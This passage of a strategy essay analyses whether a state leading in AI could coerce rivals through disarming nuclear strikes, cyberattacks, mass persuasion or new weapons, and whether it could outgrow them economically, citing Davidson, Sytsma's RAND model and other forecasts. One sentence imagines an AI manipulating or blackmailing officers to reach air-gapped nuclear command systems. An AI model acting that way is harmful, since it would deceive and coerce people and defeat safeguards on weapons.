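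Historical success rates for threats are least informative about a leader that can take what it wants by force. The United States failed to make Iraq leave Kuwait by threats, so it went to war and drove the Iraqi army out. AI might make such a war less damaging to the leader. If the leader could destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they were launched, it could impose its terms even if the rival refused.

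## How much of the coercive gain can a rival's defences remove?

A leader's coercive gains, such as the ability to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they are launched, depend on the rival's precautions as well as on the leader's AI. Defences can make an attack less likely to work, as a firewall does; reduce the damage if it does work, as a hospital's spare generator does; or leave the victim able to retaliate, as a submarine at sea does.

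Defences can defeat a threat without being perfect. A target has reason to give in only if (p − q)H, the harm it expects to avoid by complying, is greater than A + L, what it would lose by complying. In the earlier example these were 80 and 30, so the target gave in. If spare generators and stocks of medicine halve H, (p − q)H falls to 40 and the target still gives in. If they cut H by 70%, it falls to 24 and the target refuses. The leader keeps its full gain from this threat until defences reduce (p − q)H to 30, and then loses all of it.

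As defences reduce the harm a leader can threaten, larger demands fail first. If A + L were 60, cutting the harm by a third would be enough to make the demand fail. Modest defences may protect what a country values most, such as its independence, and still leave it open to pressure over smaller matters such as fishing rights. The ability to retaliate lowers p, the chance of punishment after a refusal, because a leader that expects to be hurt in return is less likely to carry out its threat.

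### A disarming strike on nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are the most powerful means of retaliation a country can have. To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy almost all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered all three in a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs* and discussed the details in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive if AI improves gradually.

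Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might locate one by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the rival's navy could play recorded submarine sounds underwater to create false targets. Missile trucks look easier to find, since AI is good at picking out objects in satellite images. To protect them, Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires AI as good as the leader's.

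AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises an argument by the RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could preserve nuclear deterrence by making military deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists the same machine as a possible superweapon. Both could be right, since false signals can hide an attacker's plans as well as a defender's submarines.

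Cutting the weapons off from their commanders might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the captain to fire if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Missile defence looks harder still. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

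The leader would also have to succeed everywhere at once. If it had an independent 95% chance of sinking each of a rival's 12 submarines, it would have only a 54% chance of sinking all 12, and a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the leader could know such odds, because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real targets. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle in a bomb, perhaps by the routes drug traffickers use.

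As long as both sides can retaliate, the side that cares more about a dispute keeps its advantage. Fearon argues that even a vastly larger economy does little to offset that advantage. North Korea has about 7% of America's population, but the United States has not made it stop developing nuclear weapons.

Others think a large enough AI lead could change this. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leader might then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of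 people instead of millions, and a president might be less reluctant to order it. A follower could build more missiles, but perhaps not as cheaply as the leader could counter them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts and nuclear weapons especially quickly.

Pimpale gives good reasons not to treat today's obstacles as permanent. But a follower would see thousands of satellites going up and could start responding before the system was complete. Winter-Levy is more worried about a leader that suddenly gets better at interpreting data it already collects, because its rivals might not notice. The follower is in danger whenever the leader's AI improves faster than the follower can adapt. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy similarly became good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier than American ones, but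 it was never good enough for a splendid first strike.

Strategists also disagree about the value of a partly successful strike. Suppose the leader could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles. Most academic theorists think the remaining five would still deter the leader, because losing even a few cities would be a catastrophe. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit damage makes their threats more believable. If the governments are right, AI could increase the leader's coercive gain well before a disarming strike became safe.

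Most countries lack nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers can't credibly threaten to use theirs in every dispute. Fearon thinks the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Relying on retaliation can also be dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk rapid escalation if they are confident they could strike back. A follower that lost this confidence might automate part of its response or let lower-ranking officers launch. Even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis," as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it.

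### Cyberattack on infrastructure

All three effects of defence matter against cyberattack. Good security keeps most intruders out, backups and manual controls shorten a blackout, and the attacker may fear retaliation.

The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had adopted tools that security teams use to test their own networks. The AI agents in these tools search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human hackers, and at little cost. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

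None of the weaknesses was new. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen, but many organisations hadn't followed it. Neglect is also more dangerous than it used to be, because an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. How much of the coercive gain defences remove depends on the precautions people have actually taken, and many of those precautions will come late.

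These attackers were also far weaker than a superpower with a large lead. They relied heavily on cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. They were also noisy and so easy to detect. A leading state might find flaws that nobody else knew about and exploit them quietly. Good practice can't fix a flaw the defender doesn't know about, though it may limit how far an intruder gets. The NCSC's "nearly everything" is therefore close to a best case for the defender. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations.

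AI can help defenders find flaws as well. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet reliable enough.

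Because some attacks will get through, recovery matters as much as prevention, and equipment such as spare transformers has to be in place before a blackout. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience. Participants in RAND crisis exercises, faced with an imagined attack by AI-controlled machines, also wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan before the crisis began (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

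Retaliation is less dependable, because the victim may not be able to prove who attacked it. Retaliation matters more against larger attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, giving its owner "subnuclear dominance," or the power to subdue rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country could answer any coercive threat to its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If so, the leader's best opportunities are attacks painful enough to win concessions but too small to make a nuclear response believable. The follower has to counter those attacks mainly with its own security and its ability to recover.

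### Mass persuasion

A leader might also use AI to change what people in the rival country believe. This is coercive only if it harms the rival, as secret manipulation does. A newspaper that foreigners choose to read because they like it doesn't count.

If the leader's AI could persuade most people of anything, the follower's missiles and firewalls would be useless, because the follower's own citizens would demand whatever the leader wanted. Fearon calls this a godlike power against which almost nothing could be done, but considers it fanciful. Influence campaigns are more likely to produce distrust and division, as social media already has.

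The main protection against mass persuasion is therefore that it probably won't work, because people hear competing messages and those who distrust everything are hard to win over. But distrust also makes a society worse at acting together, as Fearon points out, and most other defences need people to cooperate. For example, people who believe a blackout drill is a hoax won't take part in it.

Dividing a rival's politics gains the leader less than making the rival obey would. A propaganda campaign that deadlocks the rival's parliament does not deliver a province or a trade concession, and might stop the rival's government from making a concession it was willing to make. A paralysed rival might still be useful to a leader that planned to use force elsewhere. Threatening retaliation would do little to deter such campaigns, since it is hard to prove where a rumour began. Fearon also expects states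 to find it very difficult to limit propaganda by agreement.

Targeting a few important people could be more dangerous than trying to persuade millions. States can protect nuclear command systems from hackers by air-gapping them, which means keeping them physically separate from outside networks. An AI that could manipulate or blackmail the right officers might get around that separation. Fearon raises this possibility and admits having no answer to it.

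### Weapons from new science

The follower's engineers can prepare for a cyberattack because they know roughly what one looks like, but they can't prepare for a weapon that no one has invented. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "unknown unknowns" as well as electromagnetic weapons and advanced drones.

A follower can reduce the damage from many possible weapons by spreading out its forces, storing food and keeping factories ready to make new vaccines, though these measures might be useless against something truly unexpected. Retaliation is the broadest protection, because a country can respond to an attack without understanding the weapon behind it. It fails if the victim can't identify the attacker, or if the new weapon also disables the forces that would retaliate.

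The delay between a discovery and a usable weapon gives the follower some time. Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how to use it. Some weapons may also be too dangerous for their owner to use. A state that released an engineered disease would have to keep its own people from catching it, and Fearon suspects that human genetic variation would make a precisely targeted disease hard to design.

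But defences also take time to build. In the OpenAI paper's example, undersea sensing advances ten times faster. By the time the US Navy deployed the last of twelve new missile submarines, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. The follower may have to rely on equipment it ordered twenty years earlier to defend against weapons the leader could choose after the breakthrough.

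### Resilient Equilibrium and the Conquistadors

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that, in the most extreme outcome, a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ..." Hendrycks and colleagues base this on the faster pace of military invention, not on any one weapon.

The comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs leaves out retaliation. The Aztecs had no way to attack Spain, whereas the United States and China can destroy each other's cities. The comparison would hold between nuclear powers only if the leader could first prevent nuclear retaliation. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic, so better weapons only partly explain his victory.

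A claim about weapons that nobody can describe is also hard to test. Fearon argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence would be adequate, but racing to build it would make little sense either, because people couldn't trust even their own government with such power. This makes the claim a poor guide to which defences are worth buying, though it could still be true.

Michael Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that AI power will arrive gradually and unevenly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields well before others. In biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions, cause and effect may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate results. Even where AI helps a great deal, someone still has to check the discoveries and manufacture the goods.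 Mazarr also thinks researchers will need several new approaches to AI, which would make progress even more uneven. On this view, there will be no single moment when one state can disarm all the others.

The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would back the promise with openness and with restraint in using new AI capabilities. They could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to overcome the two countries' distrust, so the United States would also need good intelligence about China's progress and the ability to trace attacks to their source. The other two parts are continued investment in AI and, most important, resilience. Besides the measures already described, resilience includes training the public and improving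 methods for controlling AI systems.

Resilient Equilibrium relies on all three effects of defence. Hidden and well-protected facilities are harder to attack, a prepared society suffers less, and an attacker can't expect to escape retaliation. Mazarr thinks guaranteed retaliation is what really kept the peace between the nuclear powers in the Cold War. Sabotage under MAIM relies on striking first, which would reverse that logic.

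Mazarr predicted that a series of AI-enabled threats would begin soon, possibly within months, and that few of the deliberate attacks would come from great powers. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this forecast fairly well, but they are weaker evidence for Mazarr's more important claim that a well-prepared country could withstand a rival with much better AI.

The evidence on how uneven progress will be is mixed. Pimpale observes that AI is much further advanced in software than in mechanical and electrical engineering, but that its abilities have improved at roughly the same rate across fields. If that continues, the fields that are behind today could catch up within a few years. Even gradual progress might be too fast for the follower. If it needs ten years to replace its submarines, many small advances over three years could leave it exposed. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page lists an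 essay arguing that strategists won't have the time to adapt to artificial general intelligence that they had with nuclear weapons. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change the situation.

Another RAND proposal depends less on a forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. This seems wise, because a follower that waits to learn whether progress is sudden may find out too late to prepare.

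### When the best defences belong to the leader

A follower may need advanced AI to defend itself against advanced AI, and the leader has the best. If the leader's model can find flaws in a power company's software that the follower's model misses, the follower has good reason to rent the leader's model. Renting it would help the follower fix those flaws, but the follower would then depend on a service that the leader can withdraw, and it may have to show the company providing the model where its networks are weak.

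The problem is least serious for nuclear retaliation, where decoys, netting and deep bunkers provide much of the protection. It is worse for cybersecurity, and perhaps for defence against new diseases, since the follower might need very capable AI to design a vaccine in time. A leader that withholds chips would worsen both problems, because a country needs computing power to search its own software for flaws or to test possible drugs. Input denial can therefore weaken a rival's defences even if it is meant only to slow the rival's AI progress.

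The follower can benefit from the leader's AI without renting it. When developers fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, anyone can install the update, including the leader's rivals. A leader that wanted to keep such a flaw for its own attacks would have to leave its own computers exposed, or fix them secretly and hope nobody noticed.

Defenders can also download the open models that the attackers used in autumn 2026, and the leader can't switch off a copy that runs on the follower's own machines. These models will miss some of the flaws that the leader's best model finds. A follower a few months behind might be able to tolerate this, especially if it can restore its systems quickly. One several years behind may have to choose between relying on the leader's protection and remaining exposed. An American ally might accept that protection readily, but China would have much less reason to let an American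 company inspect its power grid.

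## Can a leader outgrow its rivals without threatening them?

A country far ahead in AI could in theory become many times richer than its rivals without threatening any of them, and their defences would not prevent it. For this to happen, AI would have to make economic growth speed up year after year, and other countries would have to be slow to copy the leader's technology. Many economists doubt that growth will speed up so much. Tom Davidson, who set out the argument in an essay for the research group Forethought, is less sure that copying would be slow than that growth would speed up.

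### Growth that keeps speeding up

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. If the American economy were eight times the size of Britain's today, it would still be eight times the size of Britain's in a hundred years.

Davidson argues that AI could end this pattern once AI systems and robots can do all human work. At present a country can use its output to build more factories but not to make more workers, so each new factory adds less than the one before. If a country could manufacture its workers too, more output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with an equation:

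Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start and Y(t) is its output after t years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so bigger countries grow faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.01 and that the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1. The leader begins by growing at 2% a year and the follower at 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
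|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower has lost nothing in these 49 years. Its output and growth rate have both almost doubled. It is on the same path as the leader, always exactly 50 years behind, and will reach an output of 2 in year 50. This constant delay matters more and more because the leader produces so much more in each year.

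Davidson makes the same point with more familiar figures. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both then speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years. The 14-year lead then equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and makes up more than 99% of the two countries' combined output.

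The equation can't hold indefinitely, since it gives the leader infinite output in year 50. Shortages of energy or materials would slow growth before then, and Davidson expects growth to stop eventually when technology reaches its limits. The argument still works if growth speeds up for long enough to open a very large gap.

The equation has no term for the follower's army, firewalls or submarines. The ratio would rise from 2 to 51 even if the two countries were safe from each other throughout. The follower could change the result by attacking the leader's economy, but Davidson leaves military intervention out of the essay.

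### Trade, suppliers and the British example

In this simple version, each country grows alone. Countries that trade are more like one large economy, since each can use what the others make. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got the new technology at the same time and the other countries traded freely among themselves, their bloc would have three times America's output and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

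To judge whether one country could get that far, Davidson compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States' share would rise from about a quarter to about 73%. The same relative growth would take China from about a fifth to two-thirds. An alliance might not need to grow at all, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about half of world output.

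The British example is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half of world output. Other countries then copied its machines despite its efforts to stop them, and its share fell. Britain also conquered India and fought wars to open foreign markets, so some of its gains were coercive. The example shows that a lead in technology can multiply a country's share of world output, but not that the lead will last or that growth alone produced Britain's larger share.

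A leader may also need less than half the world in its trading bloc. To outgrow a single rival, it needs only a larger bloc than the rival's. The rival's best response is to find more trading partners. Missiles would help the rival only if the leader tried to keep those partners away by force.

A leader would also struggle to grow alone because no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build more of these machines.

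Davidson thinks a determined leader could bear this cost. Suppose a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of what it was. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy then doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. The leader could also reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers gradually, growing more slowly as it did.

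This example assumes that every country suffers equally. A leader that relied on ASML could lose far more than a rival that had never been allowed to buy ASML's best machines. Foreign suppliers of something the leader can't replace would therefore have some bargaining power, at least for a few years.

A leader with more than half of world output might avoid the loss altogether by bargaining. It could threaten to stop trading with other countries unless they accepted terms that preserved its lead. Anything it won this way would be a coercive gain, because a country that could do without the leader's goods could refuse. But refusing would not change the growth equation, so the leader could still outgrow that country.

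### Copying the leader

Davidson takes copying by rivals more seriously than the other objections because it is hard to keep technology within one country. During the 20th century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt technologies that others had developed. A follower can start with a product that works and avoid paying for the leader's failed experiments.

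The leader's own companies would spread its technology abroad. AI that can do any mental work is most valuable when it has people, machines and raw materials to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI services to foreign manufacturers. Davidson expects factories abroad to make most of the new robots, which would then build the next generation there.

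Each sale by an American company to a foreign one would make both companies richer. It would also teach foreign engineers something, and the American company would have no reason to charge for the damage to its country's lead. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many profitable sales or make foreigners pay for what they learned. This would make Americans poorer in the short run and shut friendly democracies out of trade, which many Americans would oppose.

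Davidson can imagine a few cases where a government would do this anyway. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the state, and openly pursue economic dominance. More plausibly, the United States and its allies might extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. Such controls are a form of input denial, and the follower can't use its defences to make the leader sell it chips.

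Copying could also be too slow to help. Suppose the leader's AI fits ten years of invention into one, while the follower's engineers still need two years to work out how to make a new robot by taking it apart. By the time they succeed, the robot is 20 years out of date at the old pace of invention. A follower with good AI would copy much faster, and might keep up because copying is easier than inventing. The length of a lead therefore matters less than how much the leader can do with it. A six-month lead is short at today's pace of progress, but if AI made research a hundred times faster, it could amount to 50 years of research at today's pace.

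Factories may limit how much anyone can do in six months. Davidson considers a single AI company that tries to outgrow the world. It buys $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before its competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end. If it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than the essay first allowed, because the company's AI might by then be far beyond human level. A country would start with much more capital, but it would also have to turn designs into machines before its lead ran out.

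The follower's cyber defences don't help it copy. They protect its own designs, which won't close the gap if the leader's are better.

A coalition might also hesitate to stop trading with outsiders because some of its members could later do the same to the rest. In a world of 100 equally rich people, 51 could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the original group might foresee this and prefer that nobody broke away. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a coalition together. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions from splitting off.

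### Energy from space

A lead in technology should end when there is little left to invent. The leader's growth would slow, other countries would keep copying, and eventually they would know everything the leader knew. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space.

If a country could collect the solar energy that misses the Earth, and had enough raw materials to use it, world output might rise about a billionfold. Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output when this becomes possible, and each country claims energy in proportion to the size of its economy. The leader's share then stays at 90%. Without these claims, the follower could have erased the lead by copying the leader's technology, but now it would have only a ninth as much energy to run that technology on, so the lead would be permanent.

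To avoid this, the follower would need rockets and solar collectors of its own in time, not better defences at home.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

In Davidson's equation, growth depends only on the size of an economy. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a more detailed model to find out when an AI lead would shrink and when it would compound. The model has two blocs whose AI can fully replace human labour, and it tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely their economies use it. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power they have to run it.

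Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two blocs are level and a gap of 0.7 means the leader is about twice as far along. The leader begins with a head start in all three. Once the head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

The τ term applies only when z is larger than h, that is, when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. The income gap, y, grows with the other gaps.

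Each λ (lambda) describes how a gap would change if nothing else affected it. A negative value means the gap closes by itself, as the follower copies the leader or the leader runs out of new uses for AI. If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves about every five years. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, but allows λx to be positive. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research and the technology gap widens by itself.

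The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. β (beta) is how much a bloc's AI improves with use, which produces data and experience. ρ (rho) is how much use increases as the AI improves. μ (mu) is how much extra income goes into more hardware.

These links can make a lead grow even when λx is negative and there is no intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

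βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The left side measures the strength of the loop in which use improves AI and better AI increases use. The right side measures how quickly the two gaps close on their own. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though technology spreads quickly to the follower. In another case, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

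When hardware is scarce, the condition is different:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here the leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI. That experience improves its AI, which raises its income again. With β at 0.9, μ at 0.1, and λx and λh at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. A chip shortage may create what Sytsma calls a hardware moat, protecting the leader's position rather than giving the follower time, because the leader can afford more of the scarce chips.

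The model has no variable for defence, and it includes no war or sabotage. Sytsma in effect assumes that neither bloc ever hurts the other, which is what perfect defences would achieve. Any gain the leader makes in the model is therefore positional, and better defences could not reduce it. Sytsma also says that the term "decisive economic advantage" does not imply coercive dominance, and leaves open whether such an advantage would bring political or military power.

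### Four thousand simulated rivalries

Nobody knows the true values of these letters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment moved to wherever it was most productive, quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

In about 21% of the runs, the blocs were on course to become equal again. In about 28%, the gap was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. In the remaining 51% or so, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To become 100 times richer in 20 years from a level start, a leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival.

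A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, as did fast investment:

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in 20% to 24% of runs, regardless of the size of the head start. In the model, whether the lead lasts depends on the feedback between the gaps, while the size of the early lead affects how rich the leader gets.

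Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had an intelligence explosion. Hardware moats accounted for 80 of the others and development flywheels for two. Flywheels were rare partly because a leader that kept using more AI soon ran short of hardware, after which the hardware loop took over. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, according to a shorter essay about the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

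These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma picked the values, above all the range for λx, so the 51% isn't the probability that an AI leader becomes 100 times richer than its rival. Sytsma picked λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion. That count results from how Sytsma set up the test and isn't evidence that an intelligence explosion is likely.

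A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the runs without one. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had only a one-in-ten chance of happening could combine the figures like this:

0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 5.5% ≈ 13%

Someone who put the chance at nine in ten would get about 70%. The model can't tell us which of these people is right.

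Even these figures depend on how strong the explosions are. Sytsma reached the upper limit of 0.50 by supposing that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of the improvement would raise the quality of a bloc's AI, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying. The quarter is a simplifying assumption. If only an eighth survived, the limit would be about 0.26, and fewer leads would become extreme within 20 years.

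Other simplifications probably exaggerate the gaps too. The model holds the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if this helped it catch up, the gap would become very large but eventually stop widening. The model also omits trade in goods and third countries. Davidson's argument about trading blocs suggests this is a serious omission, because a follower with rich trading partners would be harder to leave behind.

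The simulations are more useful for showing what to watch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that appeared to match the best American ones, many people concluded that China was catching up. In Sytsma's terms, the release was good news for China about x but little evidence about z or h. A country slightly behind in AI research might still gain a lasting economic lead by putting AI into more of its factories and offices. Sytsma also tested ways for the follower to respond, but these slow the leader down rather than make the follower harder to attack.

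### A second Great Divergence?

Historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In January, President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI could bring about another. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, repeated the comparison in April. The economists gave no firm answer, but they collected other people's forecasts and measured which countries were ahead.

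Most forecasts are much smaller than Davidson's and Sytsma's. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by a total of 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expected it to raise world output by 7%. The highest ten-year estimate, from Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, was 20% to 45% for the United States. The Council compares these figures with the information technology revolution, which by one estimate raised American output by about 14%.

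Even growth at the highest estimate would leave the gap far short of 100-fold. If AI made the American economy 45% larger and did nothing for China's, the ratio between them would rise by 45%. If both economies grew by the same percentage, the ratio would not change, so we can learn little about who will pull ahead from forecasts of a large effect on world output.

The Council thought the lowest estimates already looked too low, because spending on AI had added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But that spending was mostly investment. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction whether or not the AI inside it later makes anyone more productive.

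Nearly all these forecasts assume that AI will replace only some human work. The exception is a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that output could grow by 45% or more a year if machines could do every job. An economy growing at 45% a year would be 41 times as large after ten years. The Council mentions this result but otherwise excludes AI that can do all human work from its study.

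The gap between the small growth forecasts and the enormous ones comes mostly from whether they assume that some essential jobs will still need people. If some do, a shortage of people limits growth, however good AI is at everything else. If none do, a country can keep adding machines to do the work, and Davidson's loop can begin. Sytsma also examined a version of the RAND model in which AI replaces people only imperfectly. A decisive economic advantage was still possible, but using more AI widened the income gap less while human work remained important.

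The Council's measurements show a large American lead in private investment and computing power but a small one in technology. In 2024 private companies invested $109 billion in AI in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government also spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the computing power in a sample of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025. But seven countries had models among the world's best 200, and Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the United States. Sytsma's hardware moat would matter most under these conditions, if the leader could turn its chips into income.

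A new divergence might also leave poor countries further behind than it leaves China. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of global AI use in 2024, while middle-income countries accounted for half. According to the Council, countries that use little AI tend to lack reliable electricity, data centres, internet access and digital skills. The original Great Divergence likewise separated countries that industrialised from those that did not more than it separated the leading industrial powers from each other.

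The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2% in most official and private forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI would outdo every software engineer, run companies as well as a very capable chief executive, and control robots that could do almost any household or factory task. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%.

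The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity, as did offices with computers. Power stations and data centres take years to build. An ageing population and trade wars could cancel out some of the gains. Several economists also pointed out that no rich country has ever kept up growth of 10% or more a year.

These are good reasons to expect delays, but the argument from history is weaker in the rapid scenario, because no earlier technology could do nearly every job. The survey also closed in February 2026, so its forecasts don't reflect later developments in AI. Still, anyone who expects growth of 30% or more has to explain how the power stations and factories would get built in time.

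Modest growth can also leave a rival behind if it lasts. Suppose AI let the leader grow at 3.5% a year while the follower grew at 2.5%. After 25 years the leader's economy would have grown about 27% relative to the follower's. If the leader grew at 7%, the top of the economists' range, its economy would have almost tripled relative to the follower's. To keep up, the follower would have to build power stations, train engineers and persuade its companies to use AI, while also paying for its defences.

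## Do gains in knowledge and status depend on a rival's defences?

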